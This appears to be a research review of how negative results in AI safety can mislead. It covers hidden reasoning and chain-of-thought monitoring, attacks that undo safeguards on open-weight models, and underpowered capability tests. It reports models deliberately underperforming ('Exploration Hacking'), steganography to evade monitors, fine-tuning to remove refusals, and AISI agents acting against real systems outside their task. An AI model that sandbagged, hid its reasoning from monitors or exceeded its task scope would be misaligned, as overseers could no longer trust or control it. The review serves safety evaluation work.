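
Much smaller models struggle even when the prompt contains every fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three people's birth years and three statements that somebody was born in the same year as one of them. Models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing, and changes to the wording and the architecture did not make them reliable. Opus 4.5, by contrast, answered two-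 and three-hop questions perfectly when Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question and tables.

### Filler tokens

Greenblatt's results on filler reverse an earlier negative result. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reports that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better when they produced irrelevant text before an answer. Tamera Lanham had found the same with Claude. A commenter on the post argued that filler should never help, because fixed, meaningless text contains no information about the task.

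A language model does some computation at every token, even when the token is filler. While it processes "1 2 3", it can still attend to the question and compute on it. Filler doesn't add layers, so it can't lengthen the longest chain of steps as writing out the reasoning does, but it allows more computation in parallel.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that filler helped two models with downloadable weights. On small systems of equations, it raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek improved much less at adding two recalled facts, from 21% to 24%. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected if the model uses filler to work on the question. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on one task and not at all on addition, so size alone does not produce the ability.

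Greenblatt had also tested whether filler acts only as a hint to try harder. Filler raised Opus 4.5's score on competition maths from 45% to 51%, and changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference. Repeating the question worked about as well, and it also helped Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024. Claude 3 Opus could therefore use extra text well over a year before these tests showed it.

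The early results were probably correct for the models tested. Researchers had shown that small models could learn to use filler, but only with specially designed training examples. It would have been wrong to assume that later models would not learn to use it without such examples.

### A failure that tuning would not have fixed

With the Atari agents and most of the Llama backdoors, a better recipe on the same task reversed the result. Balesni's team would probably still have seen nothing even with a far larger sweep on Russ and Hay. Their experiment may well have been likely to detect the ability to combine two fine-tuned facts, if the models had it, but it was unlikely to detect a general ability to combine facts because it never tested facts the models had learned in the usual way.

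The original observation still holds. Greenblatt's questions all use facts from pretraining, so the newer scores do not show that today's models could combine two invented facts after fine-tuning. GPT-4o failed to do this in 2024, although it was far larger than Llama 3 8B.

It is also unclear what made the newer models better. They differ from GPT-4 in size, training data and training methods, and their developers disclose little about any of these. Opus 4's lead over Opus 4.5 suggests that scale is not the only factor.

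### Reading what a model does not write

The revision weakens the hope that models must write down anything they plan, but writing still helps them a great deal. A plan that needs four unrelated facts from memory would probably still appear in the text, at least with the models Greenblatt tested. Plans to deceive may need less recall, however. According to the revised paper, a model trying to exploit its reward or fool an evaluation may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, and Opus 4.5 easily combined facts given there.

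Trivia questions are therefore a limited guide to what a model could hide. Balesni's team now recommends giving agents harmful tasks and testing whether they can complete them unnoticed by another model that monitors their written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Redwood Research, covers a wider range of tests, with 14 models and 43 benchmarks. The tasks include tool use, reasoning about scheming, and steganography (hiding messages in ordinary-looking text).

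Developers can also examine the model's internal activity. Brauer and colleagues translated the activity at each filler token into words and asked another language model to pick out the likely intermediate results. It recovered 82% to 94% of them without being told the right answers. When DeepSeek failed to add the numbers from two facts, both numbers were often visible and only the sum was missing. But these tasks had one or two clear intermediate values, such as a number or a city's name, and a plan to deceive somebody might be much harder to recognise.

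## Whether safeguards survive further training by an adversary

A safeguard passes a security test when the attack fails, so every claim that a safeguard holds rests on a negative result. Developers usually hope for that result, so they have little reason to ask whether the attack was too weak. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that leading attacks on language models mostly failed even when a successful attack was possible. Later re-tests found similar weaknesses in the evidence for safeguards on openly released models, which an attacker can retrain. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has held up better than other safeguards, though recent results make its advantage less certain.

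### Attacks that failed on solvable cases

Carlini's team tested two automated attacks, ARCA and GBDA, which search for a short piece of text that makes a model produce a chosen output, such as a swear word. They ran both on a LLaMA model trained only to chat and on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to avoid harmful output. In the easier of two test setups, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, while GBDA succeeded 10% and 1% of the time. The low rates on Vicuna could mean either that it was robust or that the attacks were too weak to break it.

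To tell these explanations apart, the researchers built test cases with known solutions. A language model almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but a few unusual contexts make it write something else. The researchers put up to a million short texts in front of Wikipedia passages and recorded how GPT-2, a small early model, continued each one. They then picked continuations that appeared only about once in a million tries and tested whether the attacks could find any text that produced them. Because brute force had already found such a text for each continuation, an attack that found none had failed.

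ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. When the attacks could change ten times as much text, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. If 11.1% is a fair estimate of s, the chance of finding a solution that exists, one failure by ARCA raises the probability that no solution exists from 0.5 to only 0.53.

The team used GPT-2 because brute force takes too much compute on larger models, and argued that attacks too weak for GPT-2 were unlikely to do better on aligned models. The test was harder than the task the attacks were designed for, because other text separated the attack from the output it had to control. But an attacker faces the same difficulty with a real chatbot, which adds its own text after the user's message.

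Carlini and colleagues concluded that these failures do not show that aligned models are robust, and that an attack should pass tests like theirs before anyone relies on it. They also conjectured that better text attacks would succeed, partly because image attacks had worked every time on the multimodal models they tested. Stronger text attacks followed the same year, including one by Zou and others that worked on aligned chat models.

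### A safeguard tested against 26 attackers

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and its developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. A defence can only increase the amount of fine-tuning and data required, so a claim that a safeguard resists tampering needs to state how much of each it withstands.

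*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called TAR. It starts with an ordinary safeguard that makes the model do badly on questions about a dangerous subject. Training then simulates short fine-tuning attacks, measures how much knowledge each one restores, and adjusts the original weights so that such attacks restore less. Another part of the training is meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

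The team tested TAR on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer security. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge only by proxy, and random guessing gets 25% of the answers right. The team used up to 26 simulated adversaries, most of which trained the model for 500 steps. Some of these adversaries were added after they broke earlier versions of the defence.

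On the biology questions, the undefended model scored 70.5%. The model with TAR scored 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after them, while the scores of models with four other safeguards recovered to between 61% and 66%. TAR also lowered the score on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. Its developers reported that protection varied when an attack differed from those simulated in training, and expected that later work could fix this.

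### The same attacks, run again

An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed that the defence resisted 28 adversaries for up to 5,000 training steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, using the developers' released models and code.

They first repeated some of the original attacks five times each with different random seeds. The published results fell within the range they observed, so the developers had reported them correctly. But for each of the three TAR attacks they repeated, the most successful attack run brought the biology score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. The original RepNoise code had switched off the randomness, so repeating the test would always have produced the same reassuring result.

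An attacker can repeat a failed run and needs only one success, so a developer who reports one run, or the average of several, can make a safeguard look much safer than it is.

Averaging over different attacks also makes a safeguard look stronger than it is. Of TAR's 28 adversaries, 20 were variations on one kind of fine-tuning with one dataset, and only two used the method that worked best. Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two restore it to 70%. The average is 28%, which makes the safeguard look successful even though an attacker can choose one of the two attacks that work.

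Modest changes to the training configuration, or a different implementation of the same attack, also made some failed attacks succeed reliably. One version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, but over 45% when Qi's team changed how they asked the questions and read the answers. A later version did not have this weakness, but it was too reluctant to answer harmless biology questions.

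Qi and colleagues also tested whether the defences had removed the knowledge, as their developers intended. Both models largely recovered the knowledge after training on material that does not contain it, so much of it must still have been in the weights. Qi's team suspect that TAR resisted attacks, when it did, by making the attacker's training unstable. Such a defence weakens the attacker's optimisation and may fail once the attacker tunes the training better.

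TAR still made some attacks harder in the re-evaluation. The later version of TAR's paper cites the re-evaluation and claims resistance to hundreds of training steps, not thousands. Qi's team recommend limiting claims in this way and compare it to the rating of safes, where one certificate means only that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

### A wider search

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, with an automated search of 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in all. It scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, by no more than a tenth.

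When the team removed the limit on how much ability a model could lose, one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. The model complied with harmful requests but probably could not have helped much with them.

Every model, including five with added defences, scored at least 0.74 under its worst attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model defended with TAR scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of this drop came from answers in the wrong format.

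The defences might have failed because their own settings were poor. Hossain and colleagues built further defended models using the settings in the original papers, then tuned two of the defences with a search like the one they had used for the attacks. Tuning helped against a deliberately weakened attack, where a defence called Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 in the best case. But every version of both defences still scored 0.82 or more against the full attack. Poor tuning is therefore a less likely explanation for the failures, at least for those two defences.

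Hossain and colleagues write that developers often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred. They take this comparison from Casper and colleagues, whose published paper gives the developers' claims in training examples and the testers' figure in steps. Part of the gap may come from this difference in units, because 10,000 examples take only about 310 steps at 32 examples per step. But the original claim for TAR was 5,000 steps, and it did not hold up in outside testing.

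### Attacks without fine-tuning

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, against two well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the stronger attack raised the success rate against SEAM from 2% or less to between 73% and 96% on three benchmarks. TAR did better, with attack success rates of 26% and 62% on two of them. On the third, one table in the paper gives 33% and another gives 77%.

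In these figures, a request counts as answered if any of 96 versions of the attack worked on it. On the first benchmark, the team also used separate requests to choose a single version. That version succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM but only 6% against TAR, compared with 5% for TAR with no attack. The evidence against SEAM is therefore much stronger. The experiment also tested refusal of harmful requests, for which TAR's developers had reported only a small benefit. They had also limited their claims to fine-tuning attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that this limit excludes attacks that take fewer resources and are realistic for open-weight models.

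### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR and SEAM are meant to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) instead removed documents about hazardous biology before training began. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering, and saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

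The team then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on up to about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. The attack used more steps and more distinct examples than any of the ten earlier studies the team compared it with. Training on unrelated text, which had defeated TAR and RepNoise, also did not bring the knowledge back in the filtered models.

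This negative result is much better tested than the original claims for TAR, but mainly because the attacks were longer. The team describes four runs per model, all at one learning rate, whereas *TamperBench* searched 40 configurations per attack. *TamperBench* did not test filtering, so the long attack and the wide search covered different safeguards.

Other researchers have confirmed that filtering helps, though not always by as much. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and compared filtering with RMU, a leading method for making a trained model forget. In models with 1.8 billion weights, attackers needed 13 times as many training tokens to undo the filtering of individual tokens as to undo RMU, but only 1.5 times as many to undo the filtering of whole documents, which is closer to O'Brien's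 method. Filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, though larger models needed more compute. The paper still calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. It also describes the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* as the most needed to recover the lost performance, which treats the attack as having succeeded by that point rather than failed.

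*DETER* (2026) found that suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining made it substantially harder to restore than filtering alone did. But even the two largest models caught up with unfiltered ones well before the attack reached 0.08% of the amount of pretraining.

Slow relearning could also mean that a safeguard has damaged the model's general ability to learn. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests for this. Its removal method, SGTM, left the model slightly worse at general knowledge than filtering did, so the researchers compared it with filtered models from earlier in training, when their general knowledge was equally poor. SGTM still resisted fine-tuning, so general damage did not explain the result.

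### The same model, learning at a different speed

The most direct challenge to *Deep Ignorance* came in October 2026, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026). Domenic Rosati, who led the team, had also led the work on RepNoise. His team re-tested the models that O'Brien's team had released. They applied a change to the weights that takes little compute and leaves a model's answers the same, but alters how quickly it learns from further training. The table shows average accuracy on the biology benchmark after 293 training updates, over three seeds.

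| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

With the change, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered model did. The change also made an unfiltered model learn more slowly than a filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had seen all the dangerous material. Slow learning in one test is therefore not good evidence that knowledge is missing.

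Rosati and colleagues also prove, by constructing a simple example, that a model containing no information about the right answers can learn them in a single step. A model's lack of knowledge at release therefore does not by itself guarantee that an attack will be slow.

At one point they call the original resistance an artefact of how the weights represent the model, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion they also state, which is limited to these runs and this budget. On new questions, the changed filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, although with three seeds the difference could be due to chance. The test lasted 293 updates, compared with 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, so it does not show whether the gap in longer attacks would also disappear.

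### What an attacker would have to pay

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training. Their attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. Casper and colleagues write that such an attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Good training data may be expensive for an attacker. O'Brien's team note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and that truly hazardous material could be harder to assemble. But nobody knows how good an attacker's data has to be, so the cost of obtaining it is uncertain.

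Filtering also protects against only some kinds of harm. Casper and colleagues report that it works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or tendencies such as rudeness, and that one version was ineffective on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies a document containing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, adding a second safeguard helped against supplied documents, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with them.

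## Whether a model lacks a dangerous capability

Developers may release a model with ordinary safeguards because it failed their tests for dangerous capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how testers build an inability safety case for such a release. They choose tasks that they think closely track the ability to cause severe harm, and treat failure on them as evidence that the model could not cause that harm.

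The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability depends on elicitation. DeepMind's paper defines its goal as the score a model could reach with as much prompting, fine-tuning and compute as a motivated attacker would probably use. The elicitation gap is the difference between that score and the one testers first get. Nobody can observe the best score directly, and a test result is only a lower bound on it, unless the model remembered the answers or found a shortcut. Two sets of hacking tests from 2023 and 2024 had very large gaps.

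### Giving the model a debugger

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) reported Meta's tests of whether language models could find and exploit flaws in small programs. No model did well, and the team concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence against it.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the tests were unrealistically hard. The model was given a program's source code and had to reply with a single input, without writing out any reasoning or running the program. Their system, Project Naptime, let models form a guess, test it and correct it, as human researchers do. It gave them a code browser, a debugger and Python, allowed up to 16 steps per attempt, and checked automatically whether an answer worked.

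The table shows average scores on the buffer overflow tests, which involve programs that write past the end of the memory set aside for their input. A score of 1 means the model solved every test.

| Model | Meta's set-up, 1 attempt | Meta's set-up, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
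| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Each row describes a single model, so newer models cannot explain the gains. For GPT-4 Turbo, 19 extra attempts added 0.18 to the score and Naptime added 0.69. Even many more attempts would not have closed the gap. Every success in repeated runs of Meta's set-up was a partial solution worth half a point, so Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off at around 0.50. The experiment does not show how much of Naptime's effect came from the tools, because the models also gained room to reason and the chance to correct mistakes.

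The two weaker models gained much less, partly because they struggled to operate so many tools. The prompt also held back Gemini 1.5 Flash because it left out the fact that the program had a flaw to exploit. Adding a sentence about this raised the model's score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

Naptime helped less on a second group of tests, in which the model had to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76, but part of this rise had nothing to do with the model's tools. A more sensitive crash detector had already doubled the single-attempt score to 0.32. Many of the programs also had an easy, unintended solution, and removing it cut the best score to 0.55. On the corrected tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 with one attempt and no tools. Naptime alone or 20 attempts alone raised this to only 0.32, so testing them separately would have given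 little reason to doubt the original result. Using both raised the score to 0.55.

Glazunov and Brand rejected Meta's practical conclusion less firmly than its scores. They wrote that models still needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect the daily work of security researchers, because real software is not guaranteed to contain a bug.

### A plain agent on school exercises

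*InterCode* (2023) introduced 100 capture-the-flag exercises taken from a site for high-school students. In each one, the player must find a short piece of text, the flag, hidden in a practice system. GPT-4 solved 40 of the exercises in 2023, and Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 when DeepMind tested it the next year. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues reported agents that solved 81 of 85, or 95%.

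Their agent used only well-known techniques. It wrote down a thought before each command and made a plan partway through. It had common security software preinstalled and was allowed five attempts per exercise, with up to 30 turns in each.

The often-quoted rise from 29% to 95% compares different models on slightly different exercises. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 exercises, mostly because they needed web pages that were unavailable. That matters for the percentages, since GPT-4 again solved 40 exercises in their version of the original set-up, which now counted as 47% and not 40%. Comparisons within their own experiments are more informative:

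| Agent | Attempts | Exercises solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, GPT-4o | 1 | 26 |
| Original design, GPT-4o | 10 | 43 |
| New design, GPT-4o for everything | 5 | 79 |
| New design, GPT-4o with plans by o1-preview | 5 | 81 |
| New design, GPT-4o-mini with plans by o1-preview | 5 | 71 |

With GPT-4o alone, the new design solved three times as many exercises as the old one did in a single attempt, and almost twice as many as the old one did in ten. Adding the newer o1-preview raised the total by only two exercises. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did far better in the new design than GPT-4o did in the old one, although it had o1-preview's plans to follow.

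Tools made less difference here than in Naptime. The best agent solved three fewer exercises without the extra software, and four fewer when its turns were cut from 30 to 10. The largest drop from any design change was eight exercises, when the team removed a feature that made the model give its commands in a fixed format. These drops do not add up to the whole improvement, because one part of a good design can make up for the absence of another. The team considered the written thoughts the most important change but did not test the final agent without them.

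The models may have memorised some of the answers. When the team asked an agent to submit flags without solving the exercises, it got nine right, though seven of these seemed easy to guess. Turtayev and colleagues suspect that the training data of OpenAI's models included some of the exercises. This could explain part of those models' lead over Gemini, but it doesn't explain GPT-4o's improvement well, because GPT-4o had the same training data under the old design.

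### Hacking ability in late 2026

Since then, models have gone from solving school exercises to breaking into simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's hardest such test yet, a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. An earlier AISI test, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended network, and no model had completed it until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

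*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of the test, typically in about 15 hours and for $168 of computing, compared with about 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to AISI, the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its Critical threshold for hacking ability. A developer can no longer cite an inability to hack as evidence that models like these are safe.

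The test was still easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. The newer models' success is a positive control for the network, because it proves that an AI agent can break in. But it does not show that the set-up elicited Sol's full ability, so Sol might succeed with more compute or different tools.

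Models that anyone can download are only months behind the leading closed models. In July 2026, AISI found that the best of them at hacking, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months. It also reports that GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

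### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

The CyberSecEval and InterCode scores were low because testers had made little effort to raise them. OpenAI tried much harder before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

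The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then trained it in biology, using a web browser and both public and internal datasets. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so the team created extra practice material for this. For hacking, the model trained on 264 capture-the-flag exercises with a browser and a command line.

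OpenAI asked whether the fine-tuned model reached High, the level at which a model's capabilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm under its policy. To find out, the team compared the model with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High. The team also compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to see whether the release would give the public anything that other open-weight models did not.

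In biology, training substantially raised many scores, partly because the model stopped refusing. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. Even with the extra training, it remained below human experts at finding errors in procedures. On four outside tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with a browser.

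Training made little difference to hacking performance. The score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning and two ways of choosing among several answers, but none added more than four percentage points. They extrapolated pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional exercises.

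OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either subject, even after this training. OpenAI then released the model.

### How strong OpenAI's evidence was

This is much better evidence of inability than a low score on an unmodified model, because the team changed the weights, chose training data to suit the tests and tried several other methods when the first had little effect. The rise in biology scores also shows that the training could work.

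The comparison with other open-weight models was also cautious. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added to existing risks.

The comparison with o3 is less secure. It shows that the fine-tuned model was below High only if OpenAI had been right about o3. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that reviewed OpenAI's methods, pointed out that o3 had already exceeded expert scores on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in procedures, so much depended on a single test. (o3 was also below experts on a newer test that OpenAI introduced in the study.)

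The negative result for hacking is weaker than the one for biology. Most of the model's failures came from using time and tools poorly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues thought hacking practice was unlikely to fix such general weaknesses, since the model had already been trained extensively as an agent. But better agent design had fixed comparable problems in the InterCode exercises, and the team used only simple tools. They acknowledge that a more elaborate agent might have done better, that their training data was small, and that an attacker could restore knowledge by training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. The zeros on simulated networks are also little help in comparing gpt-oss with o3, because o3 scored zero as well.

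METR made 17 recommendations, including the extra training on material similar to ProtocolQA. OpenAI said it adopted nine, but METR counted eight. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones and part of the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how far below those thresholds the model was.

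The review was also narrow. OpenAI limited its scope to improvements OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and METR did not judge whether the company should release the model. The threat model excluded cases such as a start-up heavily retraining the model for its own purposes and publishing the result. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post. METR says this process did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the final paper and an earlier draft.

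### When to stop trying

OpenAI's researchers could have kept going with more data, a better agent or another round of training. DeepMind's researchers write that "there will always be some way of improving the model's capability at the task", so there is no clear point at which testers have done enough. One cautious rule would be to put in more effort than an attacker would, taking the quality of the work into account. DeepMind's researchers think this is probably too cautious and a poor use of effort that could improve safety in other ways. They leave open how much elicitation is appropriate.

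Hacking tests show why results alone do not supply a stopping point. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks with different amounts of computing. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used and showed no plateau. In its simplest form, this means

score = a + b log₁₀(C)

where C is the number of tokens the model may use, and a and b are constants for that model. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens then adds b to the score, and so does going from 10 million to 100 million, although the second step uses ten times as many extra tokens. Each further gain costs more, but no budget marks the end of the gains.

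Testers who match an attacker's effort do not need to find the model's best performance, but they have to guess who the attackers will be and what they will know for as long as the model is in use. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 in Meta's test and 1.00 in Google's, with no change to the model, because somebody designed a better way to use it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) uses Naptime as an example and concludes that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have reached a model's best performance.

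*Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a large margin of safety, so that the conclusion would still hold if people later found better ways to use the model. This works well for a model like GPT-2, which is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe however much help it gets. For stronger models, it is also hard to judge how large the margin must be, since a score of 0.05 on Meta's tests might have seemed to leave plenty.

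A model may also underperform on purpose. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Exploration Hacking* with models they had trained to resist reinforcement learning. More optimisation therefore may not settle whether a model lacks a dangerous capability.

### How testers set the effort in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI decided how much effort to put into testing gpt-oss by describing an attacker and trying to match that attacker's resources. Other developers state a similar aim in less detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy of using fine-tuning, better prompts and whatever tools work best, with resources scaled to those of the relevant attackers. The evaluation gave the policy 75% on this point and called for more detail on the resources the company expected attackers to have and how much computing it would use for fine-tuning.

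AISI's token budget depends on what it is measuring. To track progress over time, it gives every model a simple agent design and at most 2.5 million tokens per task, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI acknowledges that this setup understates what models can do, but without the cap, the best models solve so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. To see how far a model can get on its simulated networks, AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens, and it still expects that more would help.

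A token cap can turn a success into a failure. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest hacking tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, but it solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the cap. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI explains that models run out of tokens first on the longest tasks, so a fixed budget tends to hide success on those tasks.

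A low budget cap can also make progress look slower than it is. Newer models benefit more from large budgets, so testing every model with the same small budget understates the newest models' capabilities most.

Since August 2026, the risk of causing real harm has limited how thoroughly AISI can test models for dangerous capabilities. AISI had given agents internet access during hacking tests because a real attacker would have it, but in a few runs the agents used it to act against real people and systems outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then introduced live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. Attackers don't face these restrictions, so a model that fails under them might still succeed with an attacker's tools.

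## Controls to require before a safety conclusion rests on a failure

Researchers can rarely calculate s, the chance that an attempt would succeed if success were possible, but they can use the checks below to rule out the usual reasons for a low s. Most of these checks take little work compared with the original experiment, but each can give false reassurance.

### A case with a known solution

If a procedure fails on a positive control, a case known to be solvable, its failure on the real problem is weak evidence. Carlini's team, for example, found that a leading attack missed most of the texts that brute force had turned up. Passing the control rules out a weak search, a bug, or a scoring program that misses correct answers. The control often takes one extra run, though building the solvable case can take longer than the experiment itself.

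A positive control misleads when it is much easier than the real problem. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure how much researchers inflate a score by choosing hyperparameters on the test data, and found a small effect. To check that their set-up could produce an inflated score, they also trained models directly on the test data, which scored between 98.9% and 100%. This rules out a gross fault, but training on the test answers gives a model far more information than choosing among 30 configurations does, so the check does not show that the set-up would have detected a moderate effect. In a backdoor experiment, a second backdoor planted in the same model in the same way as the first is a control closer to the right difficulty.

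### The range and number of settings

A hyperparameter sweep rules out one bad setting as the cause of the failure. It should extend past the usual values until results get worse at both ends. For example, the usual entropy bonuses for PPO were just below the values that worked in games with hidden information.

Suppose that a fraction p of the configurations in some range would work, and a researcher tries n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one follows the same formula as pass@k:

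1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 configuration in 50 works, ten tries find one with probability 0.18. To be 95% sure of finding one, the researcher needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

which is 149 tries. When p is small, this is roughly 3/p.

The fraction of configurations that work shrinks quickly when several settings have to be right at once. If a fifth of the range works for a single setting, 14 tries are enough. If two settings each have to fall in the right fifth, it takes 74 tries, and for three settings it takes 373. This is why people usually sweep only the learning rate and leave the other settings at their defaults, and why such a sweep can miss a solution.

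Extra draws do not help if the search range excludes the values that work. If the learning rates that work lie between 0.0003 and 0.001, no number of draws between 0.000001 and 0.0001 will find one. Raising the upper limit to 0.01 and drawing evenly on a logarithmic scale puts 13% of the draws in the working range, so 22 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one learning rate that works.

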